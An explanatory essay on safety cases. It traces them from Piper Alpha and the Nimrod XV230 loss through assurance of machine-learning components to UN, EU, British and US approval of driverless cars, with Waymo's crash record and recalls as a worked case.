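On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of oil and gas fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators be required to submit a safety case for each platform, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, notes that a 1965 law had already required safety cases for nuclear sites.

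British safety law had mostly prescribed solutions through detailed rules for each industry. Regulators usually wrote these rules after an accident and could not keep up with new technology. A safety case instead requires the operator to show that its activities are safe. One practical reason, given by Kelly (2011) in *Safety Cases*, is that developers know more about their products than regulators do. Cullen also wanted the operator to demonstrate the safety of its activities "to itself", so the work should be worth doing even if no regulator reads the result.

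### A safety case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants robots to carry pallets along aisles where its staff also walk. It first defines the scope as one warehouse with lit indoor aisles, trained staff, loads of up to 500 kg and a top speed of 1.5 metres a second. Next it draws up a hazard log, which lists everything that could hurt someone, along with each hazard's causes, severity, likelihood and controls, and whether anyone has shown that the controls work. *CAP 760* (2010), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, covers these tasks in the first six of its seven steps. The safety argument comes last and relies on the hazard log, so it can't cover a hazard that nobody listed.

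Goal structuring notation gives each part of the argument its own shape in a diagram. Arrows lead down from the top claim, called a goal, to the strategy, the smaller goals and finally the evidence, called a solution.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The robot is acceptably safe when carrying pallets in this warehouse |
| Context | Rounded rectangle, beside goal 1 | The scope, including the top speed |
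| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately over each hazard in the log |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The robot stops before it reaches a person standing in its path |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle with a diamond below | The load does not fall on anyone (not yet argued) |
| Goal 4, under goal 2 | Rectangle | The robot detects the person from at least 2.5 metres away |
| Goal 5, under goal 2 | Rectangle | It stops within 2 metres from top speed with a full load |
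| Solution for goal 4 | Circle | Detection trials |
| Solution for goal 5 | Circle | Brake tests |

The brake tests show that the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.45 metres before it brakes and 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.13 metres while braking. The total is about 1.6 metres, so Goal 5 holds with some margin.

Some risk remains. If someone steps out from between two racks a metre ahead, the robot will hit them. A padded bumper and the low speed should limit the injury, but the company has to record the risk and name a manager who accepts it. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

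### A wet floor

A forklift driver reads the case and points out that the floor by the loading door gets wet when it rains. The engineers ran all their brake tests on dry concrete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) would class the driver's objection as an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt goal 5 without showing that the goal is false.

The engineers then test the robot on a wet floor and find that it brakes only half as hard. It now needs 0.45 + 2.25 = 2.7 metres to stop. This result is a rebutting defeater, which shows that the claim is wrong. Goal 5 fails near the door, and because the robot may not detect a person until 2.5 metres away, goal 2 fails too. The strategy depends on every hazard being under control, so the top claim no longer follows, even though the detection trials are as good as before.

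The forklift driver found a fault in the safety case that its writers had missed. To fix it, the company could limit the robots to 1 metre a second near the door, so that they stop within 1.3 metres even in the wet. The case would then need a new goal, that the robots locate themselves correctly and keep to the limit, with its own tests. Alternatively, the company could narrow the scope of the case and keep the robots away from the door.

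### What machine learning adds

Twenty successful brake tests are strong evidence that the twenty-first will succeed, because the physics stays the same. A neural network that has recognised twenty people may still miss the next one because she is crouching or wearing a dark coat. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building the safety argument for such components. Each of its six stages adds claims to the safety case.

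| Stage | A claim for the robot's camera |
|---|---|
| Scope | The camera's task is to detect people in the robot's path |
| Requirements | A stated detection rate at 2.5 metres is enough to control the hazard |
| Data | The images include people who are crouching, partly hidden or in dark clothes |
| Training | The developers chose and trained a suitable model |
| Verification | The model meets the requirement on images its developers did not use |
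| Deployment | It performs as well on the robot's own camera, in this warehouse |

The verification claim is hard to support by testing alone. If the camera misses nobody in 1,000 independent trials, the engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 0.3%, because a camera with that miss rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of missing nobody. In a warehouse with 500 encounters a day, a rate just below 0.3% would still mean one or two misses a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one miss a year, they would need about 550,000 trials without a miss. A sensible maker would add a laser scanner that stops the robot for any obstacle, and base the safety argument on both sensors.

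The deployment claim can also become false without any change to the model, for example if the company issues new uniforms and the training images no longer match the staff.

Building a safety case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the York method to an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians, and the method requires 34 pieces of evidence for one component. That system ran only in a simulator. Carmakers face the same questions on real roads, where many more situations can arise.

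### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay beside a fuel tank. A duct carrying hot air from the engines, at about 400 degrees, ran through that bay. The duct dated from about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had made the hazard worse. On this account every part worked as designed, so testing each part separately would not have revealed the danger. A safety case was supposed to make someone consider the layout of the aircraft as a whole, which was necessary to find it.

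The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was in both groups. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The review also found that the project team failed to read the reports carefully and later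 classed H73 as "tolerable", and that QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

The case also contained plain errors of fact about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority now uses as a warning.

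| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system in the affected zone detected and put out fires | The zone had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 about once a fortnight |

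Aircrew and mechanics could have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

Haddon-Cave called the work a paper exercise because the people doing it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and thought they were only writing down what everyone knew. Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the refuelling modification was more recent than the aircraft and the RAF had started to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which was a direct warning.

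The hazard that led to the Nimrod accident was decades older than the aircraft's safety case, so critics go a little too far when they present the safety case as a cause, as they sometimes do. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for instance, describes safety cases as a major contributor. The Nimrod safety case did do harm, because it reassured people and used up the best opportunity to find the fault. Haddon-Cave thought a careful one would have prevented the loss.

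He therefore recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, and having the armed forces write them with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. That December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review* that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, and the military regulator still uses the term "safety case". Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod shortcomings.

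Few of the complaints were new. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, about a decade after Piper Alpha. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is flawed. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she argued against basing US regulation on safety cases, and she summarised her reasons in *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Reviewers share this confirmation bias because they start from the author's argument. She added that regulators can't be expected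 to have the expertise to judge a new argument for every product, and that prescriptive rules based on past accidents work better.

The Nimrod fits her description closely. Other engineers share the worry. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write.

Leveson's alternative, a required process, is less convincing. In the same thread, *NYTimes* (2014), she wrote that following such a process is not subject to confirmation bias, since the company does not choose what to show the regulator. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked there why, if the bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from it. They may well suffer from it, since Boeing followed a prescribed certification process for the 737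 MAX and its engineers still underestimated the danger of the flight control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. A process sets the questions a company must answer, but people still have to judge the answers. Rules drawn from past accidents are also least useful for new technology. Regulators have a century of experience with brakes, but very little with neural networks that recognise people in warehouses.

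A better reply is to make somebody responsible for attacking the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases. Engineers following it search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and record them all, including those they have answered. They also write counterclaims, or a whole countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. The company must then answer each defeater, change the system, or record the point as a residual doubt. For the warehouse robot, a second team would try to show that it will hurt someone, and would probably ask about wet floors early on.

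Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to weigh evidence with confirmation measures. One well-known measure compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

The result runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores close to 0. For example, a robot that can stop in time on a wet floor would pass the dry brake tests with a probability of perhaps 0.99, and one that can't would pass with a probability of perhaps 0.90, which gives 0.09 / 1.89, or about 0.05. For a test on a wet floor, the figures might be 0.95 and 0.10, which gives 0.81. The calculation makes engineers ask whether a test could have gone badly, and nobody asked that about the Nimrod's 30 years of service.

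The numbers are still guesses, and a biased engineer will guess high. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a safety case for an AI model and notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much confidence is enough. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any of the techniques then proposed for calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer and no controlled experiment. The counterclaims in Assurance 2.0 are probably more valuable than its confidence calculations.

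Independent review works only if the reviewers read the safety case closely. QinetiQ was formally independent but did not do this for the Nimrod. By contrast, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes outsiders who checked every element of an AI developer's argument. Two reviewers each assessed one branch, then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters.

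Such searches still seem to be uncommon, at least in published work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reviewed two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. It ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, some of which its own team had written.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody really knows whether safety cases reduce accidents, and there seems to be no controlled study of accident rates with and without them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, wrote in 2021 that engineers have not settled whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. They also accept that the objection about bias is credible.

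*Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives two reasons, taken from work on health care. Regulators mostly demand safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, and companies in different industries write them so differently that comparisons mean little. Rarity alone makes it hard to tell whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average. If it adopts safety cases and they make no difference, it still has a 37% chance of having no major accident in the next ten years, and its managers would naturally credit the safety cases.

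Comparing industries does not help much either. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence about safety cases because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and that danger is a large part of why regulators there required safety cases.

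The other evidence is mostly opinion. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found safety cases useful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues from other fields. But the sample is small, and people who write safety cases for a living are likely to think well of them.

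Researchers could much more easily test whether a safety case helps reviewers find flaws. They could plant ten errors in the evidence for a warehouse robot, give half the reviewers the ordinary test reports and the other half the same reports plus a diagram of the argument, and count the errors each group found. The diagram might not help reviewers find more errors. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

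### Safety cases drafted by language models

Language models can now write most of the text of a safety case, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it. Oluwafemi Odu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could fill in a standard argument pattern for a particular system but fell short of human experts. They suggested that people and models draft together. They tested models from 2024, so the result probably understates what current models can do. Other researchers use models to review safety cases, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers doing this for cases in goal structuring notation.

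*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) compares how software and people assess defeaters written by language models. It uses two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, and reports that the software was more consistent than the people. In an earlier study of the cruise control case, two experts had checked the defeaters by hand, which is slow and partly a matter of opinion. Software can still be consistently wrong, and two cases are too few to show how often it would overlook a serious doubt.

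Using a language model to look for defeaters, or reasons a safety argument might be wrong, is safer than using it to draft the whole case. If it suggests 50 and 45 are silly, an engineer loses an hour or two, but one of the other five may reveal a real flaw. Drafting is riskier because a model makes a long, fluent document almost free, and the Nimrod's project team had already "outsourced its thinking", in Haddon-Cave's words, when it had to pay consultants. The Nimrod case included a fire suppression system that did not exist. A language model can make that error as easily as a consultant can, and someone still has to inspect the aircraft to catch it.

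## Safety cases for approving driverless cars

Rules for new cars have traditionally consisted of tests with a pass mark. A car has to stop within a set distance, for example, or keep the force on a crash dummy's chest below a limit. No list of tests could cover everything a driverless car will meet on a city street, so the UN rules of June 2026 rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety case. The European Union, Great Britain and the United States are moving towards that approach at very different speeds. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary, provides the best evidence of how a safety case works in practice because it publishes its general method, mileage and crashes.

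### What the UN rules require

The rules are set out in UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), which have largely the same technical content. Both cover any automated driving system (ADS) that performs the whole driving task under stated conditions, including one that can hand control back to a driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the draft of GTR 26, and *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the reporting duties.

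| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to the end of service, with regular internal and external audits |
| Credible tests | Test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show how far the simulations can be relied on |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk |
| Monitoring in service | Report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year |

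The manufacturer also has to define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system may drive. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests before it accepts the case.

The ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but the rules set no numerical threshold. Draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose how to apply the standard and doesn't presume that any approach is better than another. The same car could therefore pass one manufacturer's check and fail another's. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, for example, one manufacturer might simulate an attentive driver in the same position and compare that driver's impact speed with the car's. Another might check whether the car had slowed down beside the parked vehicles, as a driving examiner would expect.

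Regulators are still correcting the text of Regulation 185. In October 2026 Britain circulated a list of requirements that have no matching assessment and assessments that have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance may go to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, described the rules as a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

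### When the rules take effect

As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant an approval under it. The vote on 24 June sent the text to the countries that belong to the 1958 Agreement, which recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and notified the countries on 30 July. Under the treaty, they have six months from the notification to object, so UN News was wrong to report in June that the regulation would enter into force in roughly a month. If more than one-fifth of the countries object, the regulation fails, but this is unlikely because the EU, Japan and Britain all supported the text. Otherwise it enters into force when the period ends, around 30 January 2027, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

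GTR 26 belongs to a different treaty, the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a vote establishes a regulation under this agreement and adds it to a list. Each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and explains in writing if it decides not to adopt it. Sandhu and colleagues expected GTR 26 to enter into force about a month after formal notification, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do that.

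### Approval in the EU, Great Britain and the United States

The EU had its own approval rules before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how an authority approves the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle, and the current version dates from 24 March 2026. It keeps performance requirements and tests, but according to a recital, such complex systems also need manufacturer documents demonstrating that they pose no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users throughout their lifetime. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into this framework soon after its adoption.

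Great Britain is adding an authorisation step after type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles for judging this, such as responding to hazards early and behaving predictably. The minimum standard would be that of a careful and competent human driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. The Act also provides for independent investigations of incidents.

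In June the department had not yet consulted on how authorisation would work, so companies cannot use this route yet. Since 15 May they have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers without a driver, and in London the city's transport authority must consent. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver to sit at the wheel and remain legally responsible.

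In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the law requires to be specific and objective. A safety case fits badly into that system because deciding whether its argument is good enough takes judgement. NHTSA has therefore mostly considered voluntary measures. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. The agency also set a comment period from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027 for new guidance, in which the safety case is one of 15 possible chapters.

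In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace the present mix of state rules with a federal framework. As introduced, the bill would also require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, whereas NHTSA guidance would make this voluntary.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Companies that write a safety case voluntarily can use UL 4600, a standard that the American product-safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects a safety case has to address, with many examples of hazards that designers tend to forget, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for an independent assessment of whether the case is complete and well supported.

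The standard also requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. In one month the fleet meets 20,000 stopped buses and illegally passes eight of them. If the claim were true, the company would expect at most two violations on average, and eight or more would happen by chance only about once in 900 such months. The company therefore has to fix the software or revise its safety argument. If no child was crossing at the time, the fleet's injury figures would look normal.

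The indicator needs both a log that includes uneventful encounters and a way to find buses that the software failed to recognise. If a car misclassifies a school bus as a lorry, it will not log an encounter with a school bus, and the indicator will look better than it should. Film from the buses, or a second program that reviews the recordings later, could supply the missing cases.

An indicator is most valuable if it gives warning before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented UN experts with a test of two candidate indicators, using recordings of American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, meaning it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored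 0.832. These are good results for such simple measurements, but they come from human drivers, and an ADS may crash for other reasons.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's staff decide whether to release new software by applying written approval guidelines to each candidate release. In a separate safety case, the company explains why those guidelines and the tests behind them are enough to establish the absence of unreasonable risk.

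Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the guidelines in a 2025 paper. The acceptance criteria include the predicted risk of collisions, the ability to avoid collisions that other people start, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity. To judge collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the danger. This is a harder test than a comparison with the average driver, because few people drive like that for long. Waymo has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell by how much a release passed.

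Waymo's own managers sign off a release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the process, sets out readiness reviews inside the company, followed by monitoring to check whether the cars meet the metrics used for the approval. Waymo has also commissioned outside audits from the German testing company TÜV SÜD, including one of its remote assistance. An audit of a programme can establish that the company follows a sensible process, but it is weaker evidence that the company was right to approve a particular release.

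### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
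| An airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Because the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison uses no such adjustment.

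The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more serious-injury crashes than its cars did, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. A count of three is consistent with a true average of up to about nine, so the real reduction could be nearer 85% than 95%, which would still be a large improvement.

Other limits matter more for applying the figures elsewhere. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The result also depends heavily on the injury rate among local human drivers. Waymo's injury rates were fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reported reductions were 90% and 65%, mostly because the human rates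 were 6.71 and 2.49.

In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety claims from American cities would hold on London's complex streets. The committee had heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the operators' claims. The Department for Transport had cited Waymo's results as evidence that automated cars can outperform the average driver, but it largely accepts the committee's point in its tenth draft principle, under which any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

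Insurance records support Waymo's figures. The department cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo also supplied data for that study and worked on it with the insurer Swiss Re. But the crash figures use public reports, so anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Together, the insurance and crash figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities where it operates.

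### Recalls and investigations

A low crash rate does not show that every claim in the safety case is true. Four recalls exposed particular weaknesses, and Waymo dealt with all four by updating software.

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes because the software misjudged how it would move |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix |
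| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars drove past stopped school buses |

Two driverless cars hitting the same truck points to a risk specific to fleets. When one human driver misreads an unusual situation, the next probably won't, but every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

The school bus violations are the most serious case for a regulator, because the law is clear and the buses are easy to see. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin reported about 20 illegal passes that autumn. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported more violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. The claims that the cars obey traffic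 law around school buses and that the first update had fixed the problem were both false. People outside the company supplied much of the evidence against them.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive driver, according to its model, would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. The car could have reacted well and still not been cautious enough, because Waymo's comparison covers only the reaction once the child appeared, and a careful person might already have been driving more slowly past the school. The UN guidance leaves manufacturers to choose between these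 two standards, a reference driver and expected behaviour.

### How many miles would prove the point?

Deaths are what people most want to know about, and they are too rare to settle the matter quickly. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−λm). As with the warehouse robot's camera, 95% confidence that the rate is below λ requires this chance to be at most 5%:

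e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 / λ = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Every death raises the distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, which is close to the target distance, but people have died in crashes that involved them. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so Waymo's count has to include his. The national rate also covers rural highways, which makes it a poor match for the roads Waymo uses.

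The same proof would take longer in Britain because its roads are safer. About 1,600 people die on them each year in about 330 billion miles of driving, which is about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. No British trial will cover nearly that distance soon, and this is one reason the Department for Transport rejects a numerical target. The Department also says that crash statistics become available only after the decision they are supposed to inform.

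Measuring the death rate to within 20% is harder still. A company would need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the American rate.

### Starting again with each software version

The calculation assumes that the driver stays the same, but a fleet's software changes often. The UN rules assume that an ADS does not learn on the road, so any change in how it drives comes from an update. If an updated version counted as a new driver, its mileage would start from zero. Waymo's total grew from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, about 50 million in a quarter. At that pace, one version would have to run on the whole fleet for about 16 months without a death to reach the required 275 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

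The previous version's mileage is still some evidence about the new version's safety, because the two are usually similar. But statistics can't show that they are similar enough, so the company has to argue this in the safety case. It can run the new software on recorded encounters, simulate the crashes that earlier versions had, and put the update on a few cars first, using each piece of evidence to support a particular claim about what has and hasn't changed. A regulator should be most suspicious when the main evidence for a large rewrite is the previous version's crash record.

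After release, less serious crashes can reveal a problem sooner than deaths can. At its present rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in a month of 17 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have about 23, and the company would probably notice within a month or so. Over the same 17 million miles, a fleet that killed people as often as American drivers do would cause about 0.2 deaths, so a dangerous change in rare, severe crashes could go unnoticed for a long time.

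How often an authority should re-examine the safety case is unsettled. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited system for managing data, training and changes to their AI, so that authorities need not approve every updated model again. Something like this is probably unavoidable for software that changes every few weeks. But approval would then depend more on the manufacturer's procedures and less on the car itself, and a company can follow its procedures and still be wrong, as Waymo's first update for school buses showed.

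### Objections and replies

A manufacturer writes its own safety case, chooses the evidence and, under the UN rules, largely chooses how to define a competent and careful driver. That invites the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about. Regulators reply that audits, tests and monitoring catch what the manufacturer overlooks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance covers confirmatory testing and the thresholds for reporting critical events. The tests are the most convincing part of the reply if the authority picks the scenarios and doesn't announce them in advance. But these checks work only where someone is required to read the safety case. Until the United States changes its rules, a carmaker there can vouch for its own safety case without ever showing it to NHTSA.

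The public rarely sees a full safety case. Companies say that it contains trade secrets and details that would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold sensor designs and security weaknesses, but a poor one to withhold the main claims, the thresholds for release or the results of safety performance indicators, since a competitor could do little with them and a city could learn a lot. Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash shows the risk of relying on what a company volunteers. Secrecy can also cause problems between companies. British officials are considering whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the car it goes into, and one difficulty they list is that suppliers and carmakers may withhold information from each other.

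The hardest objection to answer is that regulators may lack the expertise to judge these arguments. Japan has asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Experts can't easily see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. An authority would have to judge a safety case for a component that even its makers don't fully understand.

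Some regulators are building on their experience of judging human drivers. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval authority have adapted the framework for assessing driving examiners for use with automated vehicles. The Dutch authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its standard would be a driver good enough to enter examiner training. Examiners could well spot a car that drives too fast past a school, but they would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 encounters with a bus. Regulators therefore still need people who can question the manufacturer's data.

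Under the 1958 Agreement, one country's approval counts in the others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether authorities receiving an approval also need the competence that Regulation 185 requires, and Britain answered that only those granting one do. Small countries therefore don't each need a team of machine learning specialists. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, so the safety of a driverless car in Zurich may depend on how carefully an office in another country read its safety case. A new UN workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets authorities compare how they interpret the rules. They could also have a second authority review the earliest approvals, while there are few enough to read closely.

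## Safety cases as a condition of purchase in the NHS and the armed forces

Hospitals can buy some programs for drafting doctors' notes that no authority has approved, and armed forces largely approve their own equipment. In both cases, the customer can get a safety case by making it a condition of purchase. The customer names a standard in the invitation to bid, bidders explain how they will meet it, and the contract requires the winner to do so.

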